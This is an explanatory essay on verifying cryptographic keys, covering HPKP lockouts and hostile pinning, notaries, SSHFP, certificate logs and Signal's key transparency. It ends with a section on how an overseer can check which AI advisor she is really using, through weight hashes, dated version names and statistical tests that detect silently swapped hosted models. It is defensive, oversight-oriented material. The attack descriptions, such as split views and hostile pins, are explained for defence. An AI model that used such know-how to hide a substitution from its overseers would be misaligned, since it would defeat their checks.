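| After the magazine sent four pins | All four | Accepted | Accepted |

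Anyone in the middle row who did not return during those few hours lost access when the magazine switched back to the old key. Biilmann estimates that the magazine lost thousands of visitors over the whole episode.

Both groups had stored 78j8 and GQGO, so a certificate using either key would have worked for everyone straight away. Biilmann does not explain why the magazine didn't use one. It may no longer have had the private keys, or nobody may have realised what they were for.

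He warns that losing the pinned keys could have closed the site for a year. By then, that estimate was too long for people with up-to-date browsers, because Chrome's developers had limited stored pins to 60 days in February 2016 (elawrence, 2016, *Limit Public-Key-Pins max-age to 60 days*). Firefox's developers adopted the same limit that year, with rbarnes citing the risk that a site would take itself offline (*Enforce a maximum max-age for HPKP*). Losing regular readers for 60 days would still be a serious problem for most magazines.

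### When a site can safely change keys

The magazine should have announced its new key long before using it. Suppose a site's `max-age` is M, it first lists a new key in its header at time A, and it starts using that key at time S. A visitor who came just before A keeps the old pins until almost A + M, so the switch is safe for everyone only if S is at least A + M. By then, any browser that still has pins for the site stored them after A, so they include the new key.

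The software company Ergon likewise tells its customers to update the header at least `max-age` before the current certificate expires. A site can switch keys sooner if another pinned key stays in its certificate chain. For instance, if it has pinned its intermediate authority's key and renews through that intermediate, returning browsers will accept a new site key at once.

Switching keys on 21 October 2016 with a `max-age` of 365 days meant announcing the new key by 22 October 2015. A `max-age` of 60 days would have moved that deadline to 22 August 2016. Shortening `max-age` just before the switch would not have helped, because browsers that did not revisit the site would have kept the longer period they had already stored.

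This rule is hard to follow when someone steals the site's key, because the operator then needs to stop using it immediately. Suppose her `max-age` is 60 days and she has no usable backup key. If she waits 60 days to switch keys, the thief can meanwhile impersonate her site to anyone whose connection he can intercept. If she switches today, she shuts out every returning visitor whose pins have not expired.

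A backup key solves this problem once, because browsers already have its pin. The operator then has to announce another backup and cannot safely rely on it for 60 days. If someone steals the second key during that time, or if the original thief took both keys from the same server, the operator faces the original choice again. Even after the switch to the backup, the pin check in a returning visitor's browser will still accept the stolen key until the browser next reaches the real site and receives new pins.

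SSH users can get past a changed key by deleting the old one, as GitHub told its users to do in 2023. HPKP's designers did not want visitors to be able to clear a site's pins in the same way. In the standards discussion *Re-add an upper limit to max-age*, one participant pointed out that an attacker could intercept a user's connection to the site as soon as she had cleared its pins. Another asked whether Google would patch Chrome to rescue a site that had locked out its visitors. The reply was that it would probably depend on the site, so Smashing Magazine could not have counted on a patch.

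### Hostile pinning and ransom

An attacker could also deliberately lock visitors out of a site by sending them false pins that made their browsers later refuse the real site. Evans and colleagues called this hostile pinning in the standard itself. The attacker needed a certificate for the site that browsers accepted, which he might get by deceiving a certificate authority or because he used to own the domain.

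When the owner of a hijacked site regains control, the browsers of people who visited during the hijacking reject her certificate. Only the attacker has the keys those browsers will accept, so he can demand money for one. If 10,000 different people a day visited the site during a three-day hijacking, up to 30,000 browsers could refuse the genuine site for as long as 60 days after the hijacking ended.

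Even sites that had never used pins faced this risk, and in one respect they were easier targets. If a site already had pins, returning visitors' browsers would usually have refused the attacker's certificate and so would never have received his false pins.

In October 2017, Chrome's engineers knew of no confirmed or even rumoured case of an attacker planting malicious pins. Helme, a security researcher who had spent years helping sites deploy HPKP, hadn't seen one either, though he knew of many sites that had locked out their own visitors. He worried about attacks on a larger scale. Several domains that helped direct traffic to every address ending in .io had recently become available for anyone to register. A researcher noticed, but an attacker who got there first might have planted pins for many sites at once.

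The documented harm from HPKP was accidental lockout, but hostile pinning was still a good reason for concern. Any site with encrypted pages was a potential victim, while at most a few thousand sites got any protection from the header.

### The argument over removal

By August 2017, the people who wrote the HPKP standard were advising against it. The SSL Store's *Industry Experts Agree* quotes one of the three, Google engineer Ryan Sleevi, as writing that HPKP "harms the ecosystem more than helps". He objected partly because one site's pins could affect everyone else. A browser maker that wants to stop trusting a careless certificate authority has to consider the sites that would stop working because they have pinned that authority's keys.

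On 27 October 2017, *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* (Palmer, 2017) proposed dropping the header from Chrome. Palmer, another co-author of the standard, argued that an operator could not reliably choose which keys to pin, because browser and operating-system makers choose which root authorities to trust, and the authorities rearrange their intermediates as they see fit. A set of pins could work on one visitor's computer and fail on another's, or stop working later. He also cited the risks of lockout and hostile pinning, and noted that only a few hundred sites used the header.

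A participant, jbash, replied that two years was far too short a trial because a technology like this would normally take 10 or 15 years to catch on. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, would have failed the same test, jbash noted. Ryan Lester, whose company Cyph relied on HPKP, added that it was meant for a small number of sites with a particular need for confidentiality and had never made sense for every website.

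They were right that low adoption was a weak argument. The SSL Store itself estimated that hundreds of sites should use HPKP, and about that many did. But more time would not have reduced the risk of hostile pinning for sites that didn't use HPKP, or given operators control over the decisions Palmer described.

The objection about timing was stronger. Palmer recommended relying on public logs of certificates, which let a site's owner discover a false one. Several participants pointed out that the logs reveal a false certificate only after an authority has issued it. One of them added that the owner's monitoring service then has to notice the certificate, the owner has to get the authority to revoke it, and the revocation has to reach browsers. If the authority is dishonest, the owner has to persuade the browser makers to act. jbash doubted that anybody would watch the logs for a small site.

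Sleevi agreed that logging does not block connections, but he didn't think blocking them should be the goal. Logs had already exposed several improperly issued certificates, some malicious, and site owners could use automated tools to watch for new ones. Palmer answered that HPKP's strength, refusing the connection outright, was "also exactly its weakness". He was right, but users still lost a protection that logging does not replace. An attacker needs only a few minutes to steal a bank customer's password, and discovering the false certificate the next day does not undo the theft.

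Rick Byers, one of the people who approve changes to Chrome's web engine, was also uneasy that Google planned to keep Chrome's built-in pins for its own sites and a few others while refusing new entries. He asked what Google would tell GitHub if it wanted the same protection as Facebook.

Sleevi answered that header pinning was much riskier, both for sites that used it and for those that did not. He admitted that keeping the existing entries while closing the list was "an uneasy inconsistency", which he attributed to history. Pins also needed constant maintenance. Changes at two certificate authorities, DigiCert and Symantec, had recently forced Yahoo to update its entries, because its sites might otherwise have stopped working in Chrome. The plan was to delete the list once Chrome required logging for every public certificate.

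As a compromise, Lester proposed that browsers honour the header only if the site's certificate included a mark confirming that the certificate authority had checked that the owner wanted pinning. This would have made hostile pinning considerably harder. Palmer replied that even a certificate authority might be unable to guarantee that a set of pins would work in every browser, so accidental lockouts could still happen.

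Google first aimed to remove the header in Chrome 67, due in May 2018, but missed that date. *Remove HTTP-Based Public Key Pinning header parsing and persistence code* (Mueller, 2018) deleted the code in October, and the change reached users with Chrome 72 in January 2019. The official notice, *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72* (Medley), lists low adoption, denial of service and hostile pinning as the reasons.

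A site with outdated pins would now fail in Firefox but work in Chrome, so users would blame Firefox, as dbaron had predicted in *consider removal of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)*. In 2019, a developer reported that some Firefox users apparently could not reach databreaches.net, which still sent the header. Mozilla turned off header pinning by default in Firefox 72, released in January 2020, but kept its built-in pins.

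### What replaced it

Palmer had told developers to use another header, Expect-CT, which let a site ask browsers to accept its certificate only with proof that it had been logged. Mistakes were easier to correct than with HPKP because the site could supply new proof without changing its key. Stark (2022) published the specification, *Expect-CT Extension for HTTP*, in June. The next month, Stark (2022) proposed withdrawing the header from Chrome in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, and removal was eventually planned for version 107.

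Expect-CT had become redundant because Chrome now required proof of logging from every public website, whether or not the site sent the header, and no other browser had adopted the header. According to Chrome's warning, quoted in CJP14's *The `Expect-CT` header is deprecated and will be removed* (2023), the requirement applies to public certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Certificate authorities normally put the proof in the certificate, so a site's operator has nothing to configure. CentralCSP's *Deprecated headers* advises sites to stop sending Expect-CT.

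A site can still limit which authorities may issue its certificates by publishing a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record in the domain name system. Authorities are supposed to look at this record before issuing a certificate. Browsers do not look at it, so an authority that ignores the record can still issue a certificate that works. The three measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Who applies it | Effect on a false certificate | Likely result of a mistake by the site |
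|---|---|---|---|
| HPKP | Visitor's browser | Returning visitors' browsers refuse it | Visitors cannot connect until the pins expire |
| CAA record | Certificate authorities | A careful authority does not issue it | An authority refuses the site's next request |
| Mandatory logging | Visitor's browser | The owner can discover it afterwards | Very little, since the authority handles logging |

CAA records and logging are much safer for the site operator than HPKP, but neither would have blocked DigiNotar's false certificate in 2011, as Chrome's pins did. Intruders who control a certificate authority's systems can ignore a CAA record. Logging would have exposed the certificate if the intruders had submitted it to a log, but only after they had obtained it. Ordinary browsers offer no real substitute for pinning to sites outside their built-in lists.

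### Where pinning survives

Chrome has required all public websites to use logged certificates for years, but Google has kept the browser's built-in pins. Byers's concern has proved well founded, because the list now favours fewer companies than it did in 2017, when it covered ten groups of sites, including those of Twitter, Dropbox, Yahoo and the Tor Project. Chromium (2022) keeps the current list in a public file. Apart from test entries, the version dated 9 September 2025 covers only sites belonging to Google and Facebook. Firefox also has a list, which pins keys for Mozilla's own services as well as for Google and Facebook.

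Developers also build pins into mobile apps. The list of acceptable keys comes with the app, so the developer has to release a new version to change it. When Mueller deleted Chrome's code for the pinning header, he kept the underlying support for pins because Cronet depended on it. Cronet is a version of Chrome's networking software that developers can include in their apps.

Shorter certificate lifetimes have made pins harder to maintain. Zuplo, which hosts APIs, explains in *Certificate Pinning* that its certificates last 90 days and that it renews them about 30 days before they expire. That is roughly six renewals a year, compared with one for a yearly certificate. Zuplo may also renew early, gives no notice, and gets its certificates from either of two authorities. An app that pins the server's own key could stop working whenever a renewal changes that key. Pinning the authority's key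 would help only until Zuplo used the other authority.

The rotation rule is also harder to satisfy for an app than it was for HPKP. A browser discarded a site's pins after `max-age`, so the operator knew how long to wait before changing keys. An app's pins may have no expiry date, in which case the developer has to wait until every user has installed a version that includes the new key. Some users may never do so, and they lose the service when the developer switches keys.

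In *Avoiding downtime*, a July 2024 post for Cloudflare, Kozlov calls pinning an outdated practice that the company still encounters. In its summary, Cloudflare reports that pinning is causing more outages but gives no count. Cloudflare has some interest in discouraging pinning because it regularly replaces certificates for its customers' sites. Cloudflare's *Certificate pinning* warns that a site using HPKP would go offline whenever its certificate was replaced.

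### Does controlling both ends make pinning safe?

In 2023, Google advised most sites against pinning, which it said was "rarely worth the risks". Google still used pins itself because they remain useful where one organisation runs both the client and the server, as with a browser or an automatic updater. When Google starts using a new key for its sites, it can add that key to Chrome's list at the same time. Smashing Magazine ran only its server, so it could not change the pins stored in its readers' browsers.

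An alternative explanation is that Google has better engineers than a magazine does. Chrome and Firefox both pin Google's own sites, so comparing their lists helps test this explanation. Chrome allows 17 keys for these sites, all of them Google's own, judging by their names. Firefox allows 27 root keys, including several from DigiCert and GoDaddy. According to a comment in Mozilla's file, Google wanted Firefox's list to be more liberal than Chrome's.

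As a result, Chrome would reject a false certificate for Google from GoDaddy, while Firefox's pin check would accept it. Google has the same expertise in both cases, so the looser pins in Firefox suggest that control over the browser matters. Facebook, which doesn't control Chrome, also has loose pins there. Its entry allows 20 keys from several authorities, which makes lockout unlikely but lets more authorities impersonate it.

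Controlling both ends is not enough, though. Mozilla makes Firefox and runs the servers that send out its updates, yet a note in its pin list requires those servers to stay in test mode, in which Firefox does not enforce the pins. The note includes no reason, but a likely one is that faulty pins, if enforced, would stop Firefox from downloading the update that fixes them. App developers often control both ends too, but they depend on users to install new versions, and some let a hosting company manage the server's certificate.

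Whoever sets the pins needs a way to correct them that works even when the pins are wrong. Chrome verifies updates to its pin list with a public key that came with the browser, so a certificate change does not interfere with their delivery. If updates still fail, Chrome stops enforcing the pins once the list is more than ten weeks old. The Chromium project describes this as a way to keep browsers with bad pins from being "broken forever".

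The time limit weakens the pins, because an attacker who can block Chrome's updates on someone's computer for ten weeks no longer has to get past them. He still needs a certificate that Chrome accepts, which is all he would need at almost any other website. Google has accepted this small loss of security so that a mistake in the list cannot shut people out of its services for more than ten weeks.

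## Adding independent witnesses to direct checks

An SSH client that receives a changed key can compare it only with the key it stored earlier, and a browser with outdated pins had the same limitation. Neither can tell whether other people are receiving the new key too. If they are, the server has probably changed its key, but if only one user is, someone is probably intercepting that user's connection. A witness can supply this information. It is a third party that records or confirms which key a server or account presented, without judging whether the owner deserves trust.

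A witness reports only that build.example.org presented a certain key at noon on Tuesday. Other witnesses can contradict that report, and Alice's software sets how much agreement it requires. A certificate authority makes a larger claim, that a key belongs to a particular name, and everyone who relies on the authority accepts its judgment.

### Notaries that record a server's key

Perspectives, the system that Wendlandt and colleagues built in 2008, uses witnesses called notaries:

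1. Notaries in different parts of the internet each connect to build.example.org a few times a day. They behave like ordinary clients until they receive the server's key, then disconnect.
2. Each notary stores the key with the times it first and last saw it, and signs the record.
3. Alice's laptop receives a key that it has not stored, or one that conflicts with a stored key. It asks several notaries for their records.
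4. The laptop verifies the notaries' signatures, compares their records with the key it received, and accepts or refuses the key under a rule set in advance.

If the key matches the one on the laptop, the laptop doesn't contact the notaries at all. The server needs no new software either.

The rule in step 4 uses two definitions. Suppose the laptop asks n notaries and sets a threshold q. A key has quorum at time t if at least q of the n notaries report that it was the server's key at that time. It has a quorum duration of d if it had quorum at every moment from t − d to t. Different notaries may make up the quorum at different moments.

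One of the paper's sample policies requires three-quarters of the notaries to have seen the key for at least a day. With five notaries, the smallest group the researchers envisaged, q is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, so four must agree. If Alice's laptop refuses any key that fails this test, it behaves as follows:

| What the five notaries report | Test result | Laptop's decision |
|---|---|---|
| All five have seen the offered key for 90 days | Passes | Accepts it |
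| All five still see a different key | No quorum | Refuses it, as an attack near Alice is likely |
| All five have seen the offered key, but only for three hours | Quorum, but too short | Refuses it for now |
| Three have seen the offered key for 90 days and two do not answer | No quorum | Refuses a key that is probably genuine |

Notaries work best against an attacker close to Alice, such as one who controls her office router. He can give her laptop a false key, but the notaries' own connections don't pass through his router, so they still receive the genuine one. He can't forge their signed replies, and blocking them leaves his key without a quorum. Ordinary trust on first use gives little protection against such an attacker if he is there from the first connection.

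An attacker close to the server can deceive both Alice and the notaries. All five notaries will then record his key, and her only protection is the quorum duration, which forces him to keep up the attack for a full day before her laptop accepts the key. A longer duration would protect her against longer attacks, but her laptop would refuse a reinstalled server for longer. In Ylonen's example of 100,000 servers with 2,000 reinstallations a day, about 2,000 servers would have a key less than a day old at any time. A client that required only a quorum could accept most of them within hours and would still stop the attacker on the office router.

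The notaries can also be dishonest. An attacker who controls notaries but no part of the network between Alice, the notaries and the server cannot intercept her connection. If he also controls her router, he needs four of the five notaries to give his key a quorum, and they must claim to have seen it a day ago. To prevent such backdating, Wendlandt and colleagues designed the notaries to keep copies of one another's records. They left this feature out of the version they ran, partly because a single trusted organisation operated it.

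The design also lets an attacker cut Alice off by disabling more than n − q notaries, here at least two of the five, because no new key can then reach quorum. He can do this without access to Alice's connection, which he would need if she used ordinary trust on first use. The attack affects only new and changed keys, because her laptop doesn't consult the notaries about a key it already knows. Lowering q to three would let the system keep working after two failures, but three dishonest notaries could then outvote the others.

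Wendlandt and colleagues used a modified SSH client at their university for nearly a year and found the added delay negligible. They calculated that one then-modern server could check 8.4 million keys a day at half its capacity, so the method was technically practical. But in 2019 Ylonen wrote that he had encountered no deployments of it. He worked mainly with large enterprises, and outside notaries can't reach servers behind a company's firewall, so this is weak evidence about use elsewhere. It suggests, though, that the organisations with the most changed keys had benefited little from notaries.

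### Publishing SSH fingerprints

An administrator can also publish a server's fingerprint as an SSHFP record in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. When Alice's client receives an unknown key, it can look up the record and compare the fingerprints.

In a scan that ended in January 2022, Neef and Wisiol found SSHFP records for about 1 in 10,000 domains. Of the 11,524 names in their larger sample that had records and a working SSH server, 10,378 had at least one fingerprint matching the server's. At most around half had a full match, and the researchers suspected configuration mistakes among the rest. Only 3,896 of the 10,378 names, or 38%, used DNSSEC, which uses signatures to protect DNS answers from forgery.

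Without DNSSEC, an attacker on the network path can forge the DNS record to match a false key. Neef's *Improving SSH's security with SSHFP DNS records* (APNIC, 2022) therefore counts fewer than half of the records as correctly configured and reports no security benefit from the rest. The scan could not detect records used only on companies' internal networks, so the true number of records may be somewhat higher. OpenSSH has supported SSHFP lookups for nearly 20 years but leaves them off by default.

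A record protected by DNSSEC still relies on vouching. The operator of .org vouches for the key of example.org, whose administrator vouches for the server. Wendlandt and colleagues objected that this gives the DNS administrator the duties of a certificate authority.

With SSH certificates, a company openly goes back to relying on an authority, in this case an internal one that issues certificates for its servers. Ylonen had not seen OpenSSH's version in wide use by 2019, mostly because administrators lacked good tools for issuing and distributing the certificates.

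### Public logs of certificates and keys

The certificate logs that Chrome requires add witnesses to the web's system of certificate authorities. An authority still vouches for a site's key, and the log makes the site's certificate public. The log's operator should only add entries, and a structure called a Merkle tree makes any tampering evident.

To build the tree, the operator hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. Since each level has half as many values as the one below, a log with a billion entries has about 30 levels. The operator can prove that an entry is in the log by supplying about 30 hashes, which anyone can combine with the entry to recompute the root. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

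These proofs don't stop the operator from keeping two logs and showing a different one to each person, which is called a split view. Anyone who compared the two signed roots would discover it, but browsers have no standard way to contact one another, and home routers and firewalls often block direct connections. Treitz concludes that direct comparison is impractical. A browser can instead send the roots it receives to a monitor, an organisation that watches the logs. The monitor can then detect a split view.

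Certificate logs are also too public for a messaging app. Neef and Wisiol collected more than 500 million domain names, counting repeats, from them in 26 days. Exposing website names does little harm, but a similar list of phone numbers would help spammers and stalkers.

Key transparency adapts the idea to messaging. Users and outside auditors check a tamper-evident record of which key belongs to which account. According to *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), its main improvement on certificate logs is an efficient way to search for one person's entries. Users don't have to download the whole log, and the service can limit who sees each entry.

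WhatsApp introduced key transparency in 2023, and Messenger followed in November 2025. Each device on Messenger has its own key, so comparing keys by hand can mean checking several for one person and checking again whenever they add a device. Meta, which owns both apps, reported that Messenger published a new version of its key record about every two minutes, with hundreds of thousands of new keys each time, or well over 100 million a day. Users can still compare keys by hand.

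### How Signal's automatic key verification works

Signal introduced its own system, automatic key verification, on 11 August 2026. A log tree records, in order, every registration, every change of phone number or username, and every re-created account. Each log entry comes with a prefix tree, an index of the identifiers recorded so far. Yen compares the log tree to a ledger and the prefix trees to a series of index books, with a new edition for every page of the ledger.

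Suppose the log has 100 entries and Alice's only entry is number 37. To find it, Bob's phone starts in the middle:

1. Index 50 includes Alice, so her entry is in the first half.
2. Index 25 does not include her, so her entry comes after number 25.
3. Index 37 includes her, but indexes 31, 34, 35 and 36 do not, so her entry is number 37.

This takes seven lookups, and a log with a billion entries would take about 30. Signal's server does the search, but it must return the data it used so that Bob's phone can verify the result. Alice's phone follows the same path when it looks up her key, so it checks the entries that Bob's phone relied on. The real index also holds the information needed to find a person's latest entry.

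Suppose Mallory has taken control of Signal's server and wants Bob to use a false key for Alice. If she adds the key to the log, Alice's phone can find it, because the app periodically looks up its owner's phone number and username. Alice then has to warn Bob through another channel.

Mallory might try to restore the real key before Alice's phone looks, so Bob's phone needs to look Alice up again later and compare the key it gets with the one it received before. A difference could mean an attack or just that Alice re-created her account, so Bob still has to ask her.

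Mallory's remaining option is to show Bob a separate log that Alice never sees. To prevent this, the auditors check that each new index differs from the previous one by a single entry and that nobody has altered the earlier log, then sign the result. Each auditor promises to sign only one history. A false key added to the real log would pass their checks, because they can't tell it from a legitimate change.

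Signal's app requires signatures from three auditors: Signal itself, Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits. The Next Web's *Automatic key verification* (2026) counts only the two outside firms, which is reasonable for this threat because Signal's own signature offers little protection once Mallory controls Signal. Trail of Bits runs its auditor without payment and wrote the software from scratch, so a mistake in Signal's published auditing software need not affect both outside auditors.

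The auditors don't see users' phone numbers, usernames or keys, because Signal disguises them cryptographically. They can still learn how many changes the log contains and roughly when each one happened. Cloudflare also audits WhatsApp's record, where it sees only hashes.

### Why a split view can last a week

If an auditor had to approve every change before users could see it, any delay at the auditor would hold up the whole service. McMillion therefore expects auditors to work in the background, with signatures that lag behind the log. Signal's app allows for this by accepting a new version of the log if all three auditors have endorsed its history within the last seven days.

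Mallory can exploit the delay. Suppose the auditors sign the log at noon on Monday, and she immediately starts a separate branch for Bob that contains a false key for Alice. The branch begins with history that the auditors have signed, so Bob's phone can't distinguish it from the real log before the auditors sign again. At noon the following Monday, the last signatures become too old. The auditors are following the real log and won't have signed Mallory's branch, so automatic verification fails and the app shows a warning.

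She can't avoid this by moving Bob back to the real log, because his phone stores the branch and rejects any later version inconsistent with it. But by then she may have read a week of his messages to Alice.

A shorter limit would give Mallory less time, but a brief failure at one auditor could then cause warnings for everyone. In the terms of Perspectives, Signal has set both n and q to three, so verification fails if any one auditor stops signing for more than a week. This failure does much less harm than a bad pin on a website, because people can still send encrypted messages and compare safety numbers.

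McMillion's draft standard would also permit requiring only a majority, here two auditors out of three. Signal has good reason to require all three, because it runs one of them. Under a majority rule, someone who had taken over Signal would need the help of only one outside auditor. If each outside auditor independently had a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be about 2%, and the chance that both were would be 0.01%.

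The 1% is invented, and the witnesses may be less independent than assumed. Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits are all based in the United States, so one government might be able to pressure all three. The Next Web also notes that much now depends on Cloudflare, which audits both WhatsApp and Signal.

### What automatic verification leaves out

The log shows which key belongs to an account but not who controls the account. If Mallory registers Alice's phone number on her own phone, the log correctly records the new key and the auditors correctly sign it. Bob can then get a green checkmark for Mallory's key, and his main clue is still the changed safety number.

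Alice's phone checks her own entries automatically, but Bob has to open the safety number screen and tap "Verify automatically" to check them. He also needs her phone number, so the check is often unavailable to people who met through usernames, including some who chose usernames because they had reason to be careful. It also stops working if Alice changes her number and Bob's phone still has the old one.

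A failed check can be hard to interpret. According to Trail of Bits, the app shows the warning "Automatic Key Verification is currently unavailable for your device" both when it finds an unexpected key for the user's account and when it can't verify the log. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* lists several innocent reasons why a check may be unavailable, including a phone set to the wrong time, and says that a missing or changed status does not indicate a compromised chat. That is true of most failures, but a user who has learned to ignore them could also ignore the rare one that an attacker caused. SSH users face the same problem when nearly every key-change warning comes from a reinstalled server.

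If Alice and Bob correctly compare all 60 digits of their safety number before they send anything sensitive, they discover any false key without having to trust an auditor. With automatic verification, they may discover it only after Mallory has read their messages. Yen writes that the checks by users and auditors together provide the same assurance as comparing safety numbers, but this is too strong for a conversation that is about to start.

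Across all of Signal's users, though, the automatic system may well give more protection, because very few people compare safety numbers, while the app checks its owner's entries automatically. The app's lookups also don't identify the account that makes them, so a compromised server would have more difficulty determining which log to show each user, although network addresses might help. An attacker therefore runs a greater risk of being detected, even when targeting users who have never opened the safety number screen.

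Signal kept safety numbers and recommends them whenever the automatic check is unavailable. Users who don't want to rely on any third party can turn off automatic verification in the privacy settings and compare safety numbers themselves.

### Can users act as the witnesses?

Key transparency requires less trust than a directory that users cannot check, but it still requires some. McMillion's guarantee that users will detect misbehaviour within a limited time assumes that the auditors do not collude with the service and that users' devices do not go permanently offline. If Bob loses his phone during the week of a split view, he loses the evidence too. Users must also trust the app that performs the checks, which comes from Signal.

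Users might need to trust auditors less if their phones compared their views of the log directly. In *Signal and Ready to MINGLE* (Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul, 2026), phones add a short summary of the log to some ordinary messages before encrypting them. If Bob's phone has followed a false branch and he messages someone who has seen the real log, the two phones can produce proof that the server showed them different histories.

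In a simulation with 12,000 users, discovery took about five minutes when 20% of users took part and their phones attached summaries to roughly 5% of messages, adding 119 bytes to each. The researchers also built a prototype in Signal's Android app. The method works only if messages eventually pass between people who have seen different logs, so an attacker could delay discovery by blocking those messages.

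*Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) examines how far users can do without auditors if the server controls all their ordinary communication. It shows that signatures alone are not enough when people can lose their phones and keys. Suppose Alice gets a new phone and generates a new key. The server can send her contacts a false key in her name and give her false keys for them. It then controls every message between them, and neither Alice nor her contacts can detect this from inside the app.

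Alice could meet one friend, who would sign her new key and vouch for her to the others. But if the server has compromised that friend's key, it can sign a false key for Alice, use that false key to deceive her other contacts, and so on through the network. *Fortress* instead requires a majority of Alice's contacts to confirm that they have received the same new key, so she doesn't rely on one person. Since many of her contacts may not know one another, the system also shares their keys among them through the server.

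The protocol assumes that all users are online in every round, so an ordinary messaging app could not adopt it without changes. When the server behaves honestly, Alice normally needs to meet or call only one contact after losing her keys. Kucherenko and colleagues argue that one contact is the minimum for any system without an outside witness.

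## What an overseer can check directly in an AI advisor

In SSH, Signal and web pinning, checking the other party directly means comparing keys. An AI advisor has no single key that represents the whole system, so an overseer has to decide what to record about it and what she could conclude from a later match.

### When an AI takes over from a human mentor

An AI system that acts on its own can refer a decision to someone else when it is unsure. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, work out an idealised version in which an agent can hand any decision to a mentor, either a human or a program already known to be safe. At each step, the agent does roughly the following:

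1. It takes its most probable models of the world, enough of them to cover, for example, 95% of its belief.
2. It rates each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts, and picks the plan with the best rating.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by how probable it considers them, and estimates how well the mentor would do.
4. If this estimate beats the plan's rating by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

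Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor and that it asks for help less and less often. With suitable settings, it will also very probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. The mentor can still cause one, and a poor mentor lowers the standard that the agent is guaranteed to reach. The people who deploy the agent choose the mentor, and the proofs do not cover that choice.

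Suppose a system of this kind controls the cooling at a chemical plant and refers about 20 uncertain decisions a night to an engineer. The company wants an AI advisor to answer instead, and the overseer has to decide whether to allow it.

An overseer could accept an advisor because an AI she already uses recommends it, and later accept its successor on the advisor's own recommendation. If each recommendation has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that five in a row are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Related models may also share blind spots, so one mistake could pass down the whole chain. If the overseer tests the fifth advisor herself, she no longer needs to rely on the earlier recommendations, but her conclusion depends on the quality of her test.

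A sound choice of advisor can also go out of date. Cohen and Hutter's agent predicts how useful its mentor will be from the mentor's earlier answers. If someone replaced the mentor, the agent would expect equally useful answers until it had asked the new mentor often enough to learn otherwise, and it asks less often as time passes. The overseer therefore needs her own way to notice a replacement.

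### Three records she could keep

She could store a hash of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the provider's dated version name, or the system's answers to a fixed set of tests:

| Record | Who can check it later | What change it detects | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Anyone who has the file, which for a hosted model is normally only the provider | Any change to the weights, but none to the instructions, tools or settings | The publisher's at download, then her own; for a hosted model, the provider's |
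| Dated version name | Anyone can read the name, but only the provider knows what runs behind it | Changes that the provider announces | The provider's |
| Answers to fixed tests | Anyone who can query the system | Changes that affect those answers | Her own, if the genuine system gave the original answers |

A hash of the model file is the closest equivalent of a key fingerprint. If the plant runs a downloadable model on its own computers, the overseer can hash the file whenever she likes, but if a provider hosts the model, she sees only its answers and can't hash the file.

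A provider could give her something similar by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that signs a report of what it has loaded. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that any change to the weights or the serving configuration would then produce a different report. However, the provider has to cooperate, and the report does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Ristea and Mavroudis also write that the key management needed to do this at commercial scale does not yet exist for AI.

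A record of answers works much like trust on first use. If a reseller was already serving a cheaper model when the overseer made her record, later matches will only confirm that it is still serving that model. She can avoid this by recording answers from an independent source, such as a copy of the published weights that she runs elsewhere.

### How much a version name fixes

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that a provider can change the weights, safety rules or servers behind an unchanged address. Users may then get less accurate answers or more refusals. Dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 are supposed to prevent this by referring to one fixed version.

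Ristea and Mavroudis tested how fixed these versions are. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, four of them dated. Each response included a field called `system_fingerprint`, which OpenAI said identifies the configuration that handled the request. The dated names each returned between 37 and 163 different values. Even the steadiest returned its most common value in only 18.8% of responses.

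They conclude that the field cannot serve as a stable reference, which is clearly right. But the models themselves may not have been changing. OpenAI has not published exactly what the field means, and a new value might only indicate a different group of servers running the same model.

Measurements of the outputs suggest greater stability. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer models, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, one of which had a dated name that Ristea and Mavroudis later tested. The two studies cover different months, so OpenAI may have become less consistent in between.

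Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights. Anyone can keep a copy of such a model, but a company that hosts it can still alter what it serves. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

### Recognising a model by its answers

Most providers do not reveal these probabilities, so an outsider usually has to rely on the text alone. Comparing two answers is not enough, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time.

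*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole collections of answers. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then counts how often two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position. If answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources, the two sources probably differ. To judge whether the gap could be chance, she can shuffle the answers between the two collections many times and see how often a gap that large appears.

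In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected altered copies at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta published. A difference may come from a setting the provider implemented incorrectly, so it does not prove deception.

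Later methods made repeated checks much cheaper. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the answer. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce both words starts producing only one. With five such prompts and three answers to each, a changed model got a higher score for change than an unchanged one 90% of the time. The next-best text-only method reached 61% at the same cost, and guessing would give 50%.

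The researchers then checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

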